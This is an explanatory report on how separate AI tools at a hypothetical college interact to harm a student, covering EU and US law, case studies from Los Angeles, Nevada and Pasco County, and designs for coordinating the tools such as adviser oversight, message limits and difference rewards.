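Whether the duties apply to each tool or to the combination depends on what the designers intended. The Commission's draft classifies several AI systems as one if they are part of a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding regulation by splitting a product into parts, and it also covers AI agents that act together. But the parts must serve a high-risk purpose together, and the provider defines a system's intended purpose. Calder's tools came from separate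 vendors, none of which intended the attendance software to affect grants. The draft rule handles deliberate splitting well, but it is much less suited to separate systems that nobody meant to combine.

Under Article 25 of the Act, an organization also takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Calder might have done this to the attendance tool without noticing when it used attendance records to stop grants. Those duties are heavy. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) lists risk and quality management, rules for training data, monitoring after release, detailed technical documents and registration in a public database.

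None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026.

Many tools will have longer than that. A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. The date depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a private college could buy an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and still be exempt. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

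Once the rules apply, organizations that use high-risk systems will have to assign people to oversee them, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. That article is not in the postponed chapter, but the definition of a high-risk system is, so the right probably has little practical effect in education before December 2027.

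European data protection law may help Dana sooner. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stopping a grant overnight with no human involved would very likely qualify. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which makes it harder for one organization to hide behind another. (The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to contest them.)

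Moving Dana from 48th to 530th on a list is less likely to count, because a missed phone call doesn't look like a serious effect on its own. The call mattered that much only because her grant had stopped the night before.

### What Dana could do under American law

Dana's most useful right comes from the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It lets college students see their education records and ask the college to correct anything inaccurate or misleading, such as a false absence. If the college refuses, it must offer a hearing, and a student who loses can add a statement to the record.

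FERPA works slowly, though. A college has up to 45 days to let a student see a record. Dana's grant stopped in the sixth week and she left in the ninth, so Calder could have met the deadline and still been too late. FERPA also covers whether records are accurate, not whether decisions based on them are wise. Dana could have the seventh absence removed, but she couldn't use FERPA to challenge the rule that put her at the bottom of a list, because the rule relied only on accurate information. She did have an open aid case. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that students cannot sue to enforce FERPA's privacy provisions, so complaints generally go to the Department of Education.

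FERPA supports the sceptics on one point, because it lets a college share records with a vendor that does work for it only if the college keeps direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains them. Calder could not easily claim that it had no control over the data. But FERPA does not make a college log each time its own officials, or vendors acting as officials, look at a record, so it would not have required Calder to record that the compliance tool had read the attendance register.

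Since Calder is a public college, Dana might also rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. If state law entitles every eligible student to the grant, she probably has a property interest in it, and the college would owe her notice and some chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much it owes depends on the importance of what she stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. A known error rate of 2 percent and a seven-day delay that would burden the college little would both count in her favour. This looks like her strongest claim about the suspension, and it does not depend on whether the tool was AI.

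Civil-rights law would help only if the harm was tied to a protected characteristic. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars discrimination based on disability. If a disability caused some of Dana's six real absences, she could argue that Calder should have made an allowance for them. A claim based on race would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals suing under Title VI must show intent, not merely that a rule has unequal effects. Since 2025 the federal government has also retreated from enforcing rules against unequal effects. Two tools that are each fair alone but unfair in combination, like those Dwork and Ilvento analyse, would rarely leave evidence of intent.

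State AI laws add less protection than their publicity suggests. The best-known, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about education. It entitled a person who received an unfavourable decision to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. That is close to what Dana needs. But legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, so students may not have these rights now.

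California's privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions about education from January 2027, but they apply to businesses, not public colleges. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal effects alone do not prove that intent. These laws concern what a system did or what its user intended, and neither requires a college to examine how one system's error becomes another's input.

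### What Calder would need to have kept

Whichever law applied, Dana would first have to find out what happened. To answer her, Calder would need something like this.

| When | Tool and owner | Output, and the data behind it | Who acted, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:05 | Attendance, dean of students | Absent from statistics; no card reading; reader offline | Nobody; the tool recorded the absence automatically |
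| Monday, 23:00 | Compliance, registrar | Seventh absence; grant suspended | Nobody that night; the registrar had approved immediate suspensions in August to avoid an audit finding |
| Tuesday, 06:00 | Retention, head of advising | Moved from 48th to 530th because of an open aid case; score still 41 percent | Nobody that morning; the head of advising had kept the vendor's default, believing that financial aid staff would phone |
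| Tuesday to Friday | None | Dana's name too far down the list to reach | The adviser phoned the students at the top, as instructed |

Each of the three vendors' logs might contain one of the first three rows. The logs probably wouldn't include the reasons in the last column, because people chose those settings months earlier, perhaps in a meeting or a vendor's training session. Without those reasons, the table shows only what the three tools did and that an adviser didn't call.

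Calder would also have to keep the records as they stood at the time. Suppose the lecturer notices the mistake on Friday and corrects the register. If the software overwrites the old entry, Dana's record will show six absences and a grant suspended for seven. The register would be accurate, but the college could no longer explain why it suspended her grant. Calder would also have to save each day's version of the adviser's list, because the tool sorts it again every morning. Otherwise, by the time Dana complains, nobody could show that she had ever been 48th.

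## Should the tools be joined into one system?

If one system had run attendance, grant checks and advising at Calder, Dana would have had one log to ask for and one office to complain to. This is one of several arguments for joining an institution's tools, but there are also good arguments for keeping them apart, and no trial has compared the two arrangements. The evidence is reasoning and a few well-documented cases, all of them notorious failures. Because journalists seldom investigate platforms that work, these cases can show how joining goes wrong but not how often.

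### What a single system could fix

Many people who publicly argue for integration also sell it. In Campus Technology's *Fragmented Data Is Quietly Undermining Student Success and Cybersecurity Hygiene* (2026), Greg DeYoung writes that scattered data reduce support for students "because no one can see the whole picture". DeYoung is a regional vice-president at Elastic, which sells data platforms, according to MeriTalk's *Greg DeYoung*. Joe Abraham, who runs the software company Intellicampus, says in SmartBrief's *Higher education's hidden problem* that most institutions have 80 to 120 different systems. Olivia Kew-Fickus, the chief data officer at Vanderbilt University, isn't selling anything. She says more mildly in EdTech Magazine (2026) that separate systems and inconsistent definitions leave blind spots in student support.

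Dana's case partly supports them. Her adviser could see a 41 percent risk score but not the broken card reader or the suspended grant. One screen showing all three would have made a phone call look urgent, but only if the adviser had reached Dana's name, which was 530th on the list.

A joined system could also stop offices from giving contradictory advice. For example, software that accounted for Dana's twelve-credit minimum could stop the grades tool from suggesting that she withdraw from statistics.

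Joining the goals would make the trade-offs between them explicit. To set the grades and retention tools jointly, Calder would have to decide how much retention it would give up to raise the pass rate by one point. Separate offices also make this trade-off, but unintentionally, through thresholds that nobody compares.

Joined data alone would give the adviser a better screen, but the other benefits require someone to write a rule, choose the weights or take charge. Georgia State, for instance, had the data it needed and still dropped students over small debts.

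### What separation protects

Shared data also contributed to Dana's trouble. If the compliance tool had not used the same register, the broken card reader would have led to nothing worse than an unnecessary text.

Separation also limits the damage when a vendor fails. Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, estimated in Education Week (2024) that only about a third of new companies selling AI products to schools would still be around a year later. Suppose that Calder buys its four tools from such companies and that one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

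| | One company supplies all four tools | Four companies supply one each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one tool within a year | 67% | 99% |
| Chance of losing all four | 67% | 20% |
| Average number of tools lost | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Buying the tools separately makes failures smaller but more frequent. That is probably a good trade for a college that could manage for a term without one tool but not if it lost all of them at once.

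Narrow tools are also easier to test. Experts interviewed for *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) advised school districts to be wary of any company that says its AI tool can do everything. Testing even one chatbot properly can take years. Ashok Goel's team at Georgia Tech began work on a course assistant called Jill Watson in 2016, and by 2024 only 60 or 70 of the institution's roughly 3,000 classes had used it. But easier testing solves only part of the problem, because a tool that passes its own test can still worsen another office's metric.

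Joining the goals into a single score can also hide a loss. Suppose Calder valued one point of pass rate at two points of retention. In the earlier example with two tools, the grades tool running alone raised the pass rate by 8 points and cut retention by 12. The combined score would rise by 2 × 8 − 12 = 4, and a president who looked only at the total would see an improvement.

People judged on a combined score can also game it by improving whichever part is easiest to change, for instance by recording absences as late arrivals. Separate offices sometimes catch each other doing this. Calder's registrar answers to auditors and so wants the registers to be accurate, even if that lowers the dean's attendance figures.

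### Contextual integrity

Joining systems makes it much easier for an institution to use data collected for one purpose for another. The best-known account of when this is wrong comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Her theory defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it, rather than as secrecy. Later versions of the theory describe a flow by whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing just one of these can break the norms.

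Suppose Dana tells her adviser that she can't cover her rent. She would hope for the adviser to pass this on to the hardship fund office. But if a joined system shows the same note to the registrar, who uses it to decide how soon to chase her for the $310, Dana would reasonably feel betrayed, and other students would learn to tell advisers less. Georgia State's advisers seem to have chosen how to help partly from facts of this kind, which weren't in any database until a student mentioned them. A college that shares such notes too freely may therefore lose information that its advisers use to help students.

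DeYoung's article recommends combining logins, attendance and campus WiFi connections to identify students at risk. Students use WiFi to get online, and most would not expect an adviser to learn from their connection records that they had stayed in bed. A college could address this by telling students beforehand and letting them refuse.

Nissenbaum's theory allows information to be reused if the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Georgia State, for example, had dropped students because of unpaid bills, then began using its billing records to find students whose debts it could clear, and probably few of those students minded. Applying this test takes a lot of judgement, since a registrar and a student may disagree about what a college is for.

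### Los Angeles: one assistant for everything

The Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, an online platform with a chatbot, on 20 March 2024. It combined grades, attendance, assignments, progress towards graduation and mental health referrals, and sent families reminders. In the district's *Los Angeles Unified Launches Ed, a Pioneering Learning Acceleration AI Platform* (2024), superintendent Alberto Carvalho promised a tool "integrating information for accelerating learning at a level never before seen". The district later described its "fully integrated platform" as an answer to chronic absence, falling performance and disengaged students.

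The chatbot lasted less than three months. The district had asked for bids in February 2023 and tried Ed with about 1,000 students, then offered it to another 55,000 after the launch. On 14 June 2024 AllHere, the company that built Ed, announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. By then the district had paid about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024).

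AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September. Federal prosecutors allege that its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, told investors the company had earned $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000 (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, press release, November 2024). Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty (Education Week, 2026). The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged when Peetz Stephens and colleagues wrote.

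Ordinary mismanagement is enough to explain the collapse. A company that was running out of money would have failed whatever it was building, and the district did not learn of the shortfall in time. Until then, AllHere's main product had been a system that sent text messages about attendance. If Los Angeles had bought only that system, the company might still have folded, but the district would have lost only one narrow tool.

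Joining so many goals did some harm of its own, because nobody could say whether Ed worked. Katy Knight of the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, called the goals a broad to-do list for a single tool. When The Markup (2024) asked about the chatbot's performance, a district spokesperson refused to answer. The district still said it had achieved its goal of developing a product that gave students individual learning pathways, which would be true even if attendance had not changed.

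The joined data may have caused a different problem. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports former AllHere engineer Chris Whiteley's claim that the chatbot included students' personal information in every request to the underlying language model, even when it was irrelevant, and that seven in eight requests went to servers abroad. Typing "Hello" was enough to bring up a student's grades. According to LA School Report, the district said its contract did not allow AllHere to store student data abroad without consent, and its inspector general's investigators interviewed Whiteley in July 2024. Joining the records did not make these problems inevitable. A more careful design would have fetched a mathematics grade only when a parent asked for it.

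The part of Ed that did not depend on AllHere remained available, so families could still reach the same information through menus and links with one login. Although the project was about seeing the whole student, teachers had no direct access to the platform during the pilot, according to LAUSD's answers to common questions.

### Nevada: a warning score that became a budget

Nevada distributed money based on a score that schools use to flag students. The score comes from Infinite Campus, the records company whose early-warning model Christie and colleagues described. It gives each student a single number from 50 to 150, which the company's chief executive compared to a credit score in Education Week (2024).

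Before the 2023–24 school year, districts received extra money for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. From that year, they received it for students whose scores were in the lowest fifth statewide, unless those students already brought in money for special education or for learning English. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* reported that the number of eligible students fell from 288,000 to 63,000 in one year. Nevada Department of Education figures start from a slightly lower number but confirm the drop.

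| | 2022–23, by lunch eligibility | 2023–24, by score |
|---|---|---|
| Students who brought in at-risk money | 271,618 | 63,049 |
| Total at-risk money | $66.9 million | $197.8 million |
| Average per student | $246 | $3,138 |

Nevada spent almost three times as much on less than a quarter as many students. Another 34,346 students had scores in the lowest fifth but were counted under special education or English learning instead.

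The algorithm didn't cause the drop, because state law, quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, defines at-risk students as the fifth who most need extra help to graduate, and a fifth is about the same number of students whatever measure the state uses to rank them. Combining everything into one score still left no single body to hold to account. Educate Nevada Now (2024), which campaigns on school funding, accused the department of working backwards from the number of students it wanted to serve. Infinite Campus's chief executive said the company produces the score and doesn't recommend where a state should draw the line, but Education Week (2024) found that Nevada had kept the company's own percentile bands.

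The score looks like a reasonable way to rank need. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 percent of at-risk students scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26 percent of other students. Some of that gap is expected because the score is partly based on academic performance. But lunch eligibility did little to distinguish levels of need, since 82 percent of students in the state qualified.

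The problem is that the score changes so much. Of the 63,047 students eligible in 2022–23, 47 percent were not eligible a year later. Some had left Nevada's public schools or moved to another funding category, but 27 percent lost their status because their scores had changed. If Nevada had instead counted students whose families were enrolled in certain assistance programmes, the equivalent figure would have been 12 percent. A score that responds quickly helps a counsellor see who needs attention this week, but a district that has hired a reading teacher needs to know that the money will still be there next year. Washoe County's at-risk money fell from $15.4 million in 2023–24 to $10.4 million in 2024–25.

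Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* calls this punishing success, because a student who improves stops bringing in money. That is partly right, although some students near the cut-off will cross it every year without having improved much. In fiscal year 2025, a district stood to lose $3,294 for each student who rose above the cut-off, and schools themselves record much of the attendance, behaviour and grades that go into the score. Schools therefore have an incentive to keep scores low, though nobody has shown that one did so on purpose. When an earlier Nevada grant had a similar cut-off, one principal said some parents asked why the school didn't "let it slide a year and get funding back".

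To the extent that Nevada's approach failed, it was because the state reused a warning score as a budget formula and because of a legal cap on numbers. The rule for students with more than one need made matters worse. A student who is both at risk and learning English brings in only the larger supplement, 45 percent of the base amount, although the two together would come to 80 percent. *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches* (Brown and Tonking, 2026) reports that the state's school funding commission has recommended pursuing a system that adds the supplements together, which could be done without changing the score.

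### Pasco County: school records on a sheriff's list

The school district in Pasco County, Florida, let the sheriff's office see data from its early-warning system. Neil Bedi and Kathleen McGrory reported in the *Tampa Bay Times* in November 2020 that the office had combined grades, attendance and discipline records with child-welfare records to list students who might "fall into a life of crime". A D grade or a history of being abused could count against a child. Neither the 420 children on the list nor their parents knew about it. The district's superintendent, Kurt Browning, said he hadn't known either.

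The sheriff's office said that it used the list to offer students mentoring and other help, and some students may have benefited. But families had given the schools this information so that the schools could teach their children, and abuse records exist to protect the child they describe. In Nissenbaum's framework, the recipient changed from a teacher to a police officer, and the terms of sharing changed from support to suspicion. A child who has been hit at home has good reason not to tell a teacher if they learn that the abuse makes the police more interested in them.

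The US Department of Education began investigating in April 2021 whether the district had broken the federal law on student records. The following month, the district and the sheriff's office revised their agreement so that officers in schools could no longer see the early-warning data. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled a lawsuit over a related programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people the office considered likely to reoffend. The office admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000.

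This is the clearest case of harm from reuse. The database did not malfunction, and more accurate predictions would not have resolved the objection. Better management might have exposed the arrangement sooner, since the superintendent evidently didn't know what the agreement allowed in practice. Joining the data made the list possible, but the schools could have kept combining grades and attendance for their own counsellors without causing this harm.

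### Choosing data, goals and rules separately

A college can have its tools share data, a goal, a rule for action, or almost any combination of these, though all three cases make integration look like a single decision.

| Shared data | Shared goal | Shared rule for action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Calder's attendance and compliance tools both read one register |
| No | Yes | No | Calder's president judges all four offices on how many students graduate, and each office works alone |
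| No | No | Yes | Each office may text students only on its own day of the week |
| Yes | No | Yes | The West Virginia texts: one gradebook, three kinds of alert, a fixed day for each |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One platform takes every action to raise one combined score |

Calder's present arrangement is in the first row and is arguably the worst of the five, because errors can pass from one office to another and no one is responsible for stopping them. The arrangement in the third row would limit Dana to four days of texts a week without any student data changing hands.

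How much data the offices need to share depends on the rule. To keep the grades tool from costing Dana her grant, the tool needs only a yes or no from the financial aid system on whether withdrawing would take her below a credit minimum. Academic affairs would not see her debt or income, although even a yes would reveal that she has a grant. Deciding which 60 students should get this week's appointments takes more data, because someone has to compare a missed class with an unpaid bill. Settling the rule before buying a platform lets a college work out which facts it needs. Otherwise, it will probably collect everything and look for uses later.

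## Which ways of coordinating the tools work?

A college could coordinate its tools by giving one person the final say, limiting how many messages students get, protecting the metrics that a tool might damage, changing what it judges each office on, or putting an AI agent in charge of the other tools. Nobody seems to have tested any of these designs by itself in a school or college. The strongest evidence comes from programmes that coordinated help for students but also gave them much more of it.

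### One adviser with the final say

At Georgia State, every alert about a student goes first to that student's adviser, who decides whether it needs a phone call, a meeting, a text or a routine email. "AI never responds to alerts," says Timothy Renick, who directs the university's National Institute for Student Success. The system raises more than 100,000 alerts a year, according to The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble* (2026).

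This makes contradictory responses less likely, because one person chooses them all. It also gives someone the job that nobody had in Dana's case. Reading the alerts needn't take long. If Calder's advisers had 400 students each, its 160 flags a week would come to about 11 per adviser. Each adviser would have time for only four conversations, but could choose them with some knowledge of the students.

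The adviser would also need some power over the other offices. An adviser who saw on Tuesday that Dana's grant had stopped might not have helped her much if they could only email the registrar. Some vendors are instead building software that acts on its own. EAB, whose software Georgia State used at first, now sells an assistant that it says "launches the right next step autonomously". Such an assistant might keep its own actions consistent, but it would have no authority over other companies' tools.

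The most impressive results for a dedicated adviser come from Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP), which the City University of New York started in 2007. In *Doubling Graduation Rates*, Scrivener, Weiss and colleagues (2015) studied 896 low-income students at three community colleges, all of whom needed remedial courses, and randomly assigned them to ASAP or the usual services. After three years, 40 percent of the ASAP group had a degree, compared with 22 percent of the control group.

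ASAP students also got far more help of other kinds.

| In the first year | ASAP | Usual services |
|---|---|---|
| Students per adviser | 60 to 80 | 600 to 1,500 |
| Average meetings with an adviser | 38 | 6 |
| Average meetings with a tutor | 24 | 7 |
| Average meetings with careers staff | 9 | 2 |

The programme required full-time study, paid any tuition that financial aid didn't cover, and provided free textbooks. It also gave students free travel cards, but only if they took part in key services such as advising. This condition coordinated the different kinds of support by making the travel cards an incentive to use the other services.

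The gain in degree completion shrank as control students caught up. *Supporting Community College Students from Start to Degree Completion* (Weiss, Ratledge and colleagues, 2019) estimated that it was about 10 percentage points after six years. *The 14-Year Effects of CUNY ASAP on Educational and Labor Market Outcomes* (Weiss, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that 57.7 percent of the ASAP group had a degree after 14 years, compared with 50 percent of the control group. It found no clear effect on earnings in New York State. A version in Ohio did better on both degrees and earnings. *From Learning to Earning* (Hill, Warner and Sommo, 2025) followed 1,501 students there for eight years. By the end, 46 percent of the programme group had a degree, compared with 31 percent of the control group, and the programme group was earning 14 percent more.

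It is hard to tell how much of this came from coordination. In *Can Schools Outside of New York City Replicate the CUNY ASAP Program?*, a podcast from MDRC, which ran the trials, one speaker says that colleges already offered these kinds of support but students used them in isolation, and that combining them "seemed to make the difference". That may be right, but a student who meets an adviser 38 times instead of 6 also gets much more advice. The 11-university trial provided dedicated advisers without ASAP's package of financial help, and found no overall gain in degrees. Dana's adviser would help her more if the adviser could also give her $310.

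A team can also have the final say. In Building Assets, Reducing Risks (BARR), a programme for American schools, groups of ninth graders share the same teachers. Those teachers meet regularly to identify struggling students and agree on what to do, and school leaders and support staff handle the most serious cases in a separate meeting. *Building Assets and Reducing Risks (BARR) I3 Scale-Up Evaluation* (Bos, Graczewski and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 66 schools, with 21,529 ninth graders in total, to start BARR at once or wait a year.

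In the BARR schools, 80 percent of students passed all their core courses, compared with 74 percent in the other schools. Chronic absence was 19 percent, compared with 22 percent. There was no clear overall effect on suspensions or on whether students stayed at the school for tenth grade. These results may understate what BARR can do, because four of the schools meant to start it did not do so that year and the pandemic closed 11 others in March 2020.

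In the teacher survey, BARR's largest improvements were in how teachers collaborated with and viewed their colleagues, as one would expect if coordination mattered. But besides the two kinds of meeting, the programme includes staff training, work with families and lessons on social and emotional skills, so this trial can't isolate the effect of coordination either.

A broad package of help doesn't always work either. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Gibbs, Margolit-Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of another comprehensive programme with 2,528 students in two urban school districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant. To learn what coordination contributes, a college would have to offer all its students the same services and give only half of them an adviser who could overrule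 the other offices.

### One queue with a limit on messages

LinkedIn once had Calder's problem on a much larger scale. Social Media Today reported that each department sent its own notifications and nobody oversaw the total. The company then built Air Traffic Controller, a central system that decides on almost every notification.

Apache Samza's *Air Traffic Controller with Samza at LinkedIn* describes how LinkedIn coordinates messages to its members. To contact a member, a service puts a request in a shared queue. The system groups requests by recipient so that it can evaluate everything meant for one person together. It scores each request and decides whether to send an email, send a phone notification or drop the message. It then merges duplicates, limits the number of messages and holds some for a better time of day. It can also slow down a service that makes too many requests.

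LinkedIn said this halved complaints and raised engagement by a double-digit percentage, but these are the company's own figures, without a control group. Around the time LinkedIn first announced the system, Social Media Today reported that the company had already cut its emails by more than half and that complaints about them had fallen by 65 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sending fewer messages, which Calder's four offices could agree to do without buying anything.

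Later experiments used control groups, but they compared one central system with another. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested a new way for LinkedIn to decide whether to send each notification, based on visits and clicks minus a penalty for every message. Compared with the previous system, it sent 1.73 percent fewer notifications, while visits rose by 0.24 percent and the click rate by 2.26 percent. Central control can evidently go wrong too, since a similar version without a safeguard against overrating choices that were rare in past data sent 7.72 percent more notifications and had a lower click rate.

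Pinterest gives each user a weekly budget of notifications. While there is room in the budget, the system ranks the available messages and sends the best one. Yan, in *Push Notifications*, summarizes a 2018 paper in which the company reported 6 to 24 percent fewer notifications, an 11 to 31 percent higher click rate and 1 to 3 percent more activity on the site. These experiments show that a good central limit can reduce messages without reducing engagement, but not how much better it is than letting each department decide on its own what to send.

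A fixed budget also makes tests more informative. In a recorded talk, *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, Zhao explains that each new type of email used to raise the total number sent, so when a test went well, engineers couldn't tell whether the new emails were better or there were just more of them. A Calder office that pilots a texting tool would have the same problem unless the control group got the same number of texts.

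Pinterest also tested where the limit should be by randomly assigning users a maximum number of notifications a week and recording who unsubscribed. It compared users by their assigned maximum rather than the number they received, because people who unsubscribe receive few messages afterwards, which would make sending few messages look harmful. Calder could randomly assign students a maximum of two, four or six texts a week and see how many muted the college. The best limit may differ between people. In LinkedIn tests reported in *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019), personal daily limits led to more engagement than a single limit for everyone.

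Calder should be more careful about copying the ranking. A social network aims to increase visits, so it sends messages to people who are likely to return because of them. Under Pinterest's new system, users who never opened emails received far fewer of them. A college that did the same would send far fewer texts to students who ignore them, some of whom may be about to leave. Whether students respond to texts is a poor guide to how much help they need. It would make more sense to try a different approach, such as a phone call, when texts go unanswered, although the trial at Nottingham Trent gives little reason to expect much from calls alone.

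Some messages also have to stay outside the limit. Pinterest exempts legal notices, and Calder would have to exempt a warning that Dana's grant was about to stop.

A similar limit could protect staff time. In the earlier example, advisers had 30 useful conversations a week, but only 21 after every office doubled its flags. If Calder allowed each office only its 40 strongest flags, advisers would keep their 30 useful conversations. To do better, Calder would need a common scale for ranking flags from different offices.

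### Floors under the other metrics

Another rule would let an office raise its own metric only while certain other metrics stayed above a minimum. *Large scale multi-objective optimization* (2016) reports that this approach, called constrained optimization, had become commonplace at LinkedIn because most of its products affected several metrics. That is good evidence that the method is practical for a company with enormous amounts of data, but schools and colleges have much less data.

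A floor prevents large losses but may not produce any gain. In the two-tool example, setting both tools to an intensity of 1 works best, raising the pass rate and retention by 0.5 points each. Suppose Calder starts there and requires only that neither metric fall below its level with both tools off. Academic affairs can then raise the grades tool to about 1.17 before retention falls to the floor. This increases the pass rate, so the advising office has room to turn up its own tool, and the two offices continue in turn until both tools reach an intensity of 2. Each metric then changes by 8 − 2 − 6 = 0 points. That is better than the 4 points each metric lost when the offices ignored each other, but no better than using no tools.

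Starting with both tools off would be no better, because neither office could turn its tool on first without breaking the rule. A floor of +0.5 points would keep both tools at 1, if Calder somehow knew 0.5 was achievable.

Chance makes low floors hard to enforce. If 70 percent of Calder's 6,000 students normally return, chance alone could easily move the return rate by 1.5 points from one term to the next. The rate also arrives too late for Calder to stop the tool that caused a drop. Calder could watch an earlier sign, such as how many credits students are taking, but the average would still hide a serious loss for a few students.

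A floor for each student avoids some of these problems. For example, Calder could bar the tools from taking any step that would make a student lose a grant until a person had approved it and the time for disputes had passed. This would have protected Dana from both the suspension and the one-tap withdrawal, without anyone having to estimate a spillover. The main weakness of a floor is that the college has to anticipate the harm. The person approving a step would also have to actually check it.

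### Judging each office by its effect on the total

Calder could instead change the offices' goals. In the two-tool example, the president could subtract 3 points from an office's score for every unit of intensity it uses, to match the damage to the other metric. Both offices would then choose the jointly best intensity, x = 1, without consulting each other. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

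The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed another solution, the difference reward, for groups of learning programs such as the routers in a network. Each program's score is the total result minus the result without that program. They called one version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the program had never existed.

With both Calder tools running, the changes in the two metrics add up to:

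Total = (x₁ − x₁²/2) + (x₂ − x₂²/2)

Without the grades tool, only the second bracket remains. The grades tool's difference reward is therefore x₁ − x₁²/2, which is highest at x₁ = 1. The same calculation gives an optimum of 1 for the retention tool.

This works because the result without the tool doesn't depend on how intensively academic affairs uses it. Any change that raises the office's reward therefore raises the total by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the general version, in which a program can't increase its own reward by taking a step that lowers the total.

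*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls judging every office on the total a poor choice in practice, partly because each program has difficulty learning from a score that depends on everyone else. Suppose academic affairs sensibly turns its tool down from 4 to 1 in the same term that the advising office turns its own up from 1 to 4. The total stays at −3.5, so academic affairs sees no benefit from its change, but its difference reward rises from −4 to +0.5. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* makes the more general point that a difference reward removes much of the noise that other programs create.

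Estimating the spillovers is the hard part. Wolpert and Tumer's method requires knowing what the result would be without a given program, which is easy to calculate in a simulation with a known formula. Calder can't rerun a term with the grades tool turned off, so it has to estimate what would have happened, and using a bad estimate can be worse than using none.

| True spillover per unit | Charge per unit | Intensity each office chooses | Change in each metric |
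|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | None | 4 | −4 |
| −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| +3 | None | 4 | +20 |
| +3 | 3 | 1 | +6.5 |

A charge that is somewhat too low still helps. But if the tools help each other and Calder charges them as if they did harm, it loses most of the benefit they could have brought. Measured spillovers in education are often too small for one college to detect, and they can change when an office alters its tool or a different group of students arrives. Every office also has an interest in arguing that its own spillover is harmless.

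Corrected goals are still a theoretical solution at colleges. They would be most useful for two tools that plainly conflict, where Calder could be fairly sure of the direction and start with a low charge.

### An AI agent in charge of the others

If all of Calder's tools became agents, another agent could supervise them. Many teams of AI agents already have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among the others and combines their work. Tests of such teams are the closest evidence available, though the agents in them share one goal and Calder's offices don't.

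*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team across 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently, but by a factor of 4.4 in teams with a central orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before they reached the final result.

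But a central orchestrator wasn't always best. The table shows how teams performed relative to a single agent.

| Task | Type of team | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central orchestrator | +80.8% |
| Web navigation | Decentralized, with agents communicating directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in which each step limits the next | All four types | −39% to −70% |

Arranging Dana's courses around a credit minimum, a grant rule and her evening shifts looks more like the planning task than the financial analysis. So one agent with all the relevant facts might do better than a supervised team, although that would require sharing more of her data. The models in this study are about a year old, and newer ones may plan better in teams.

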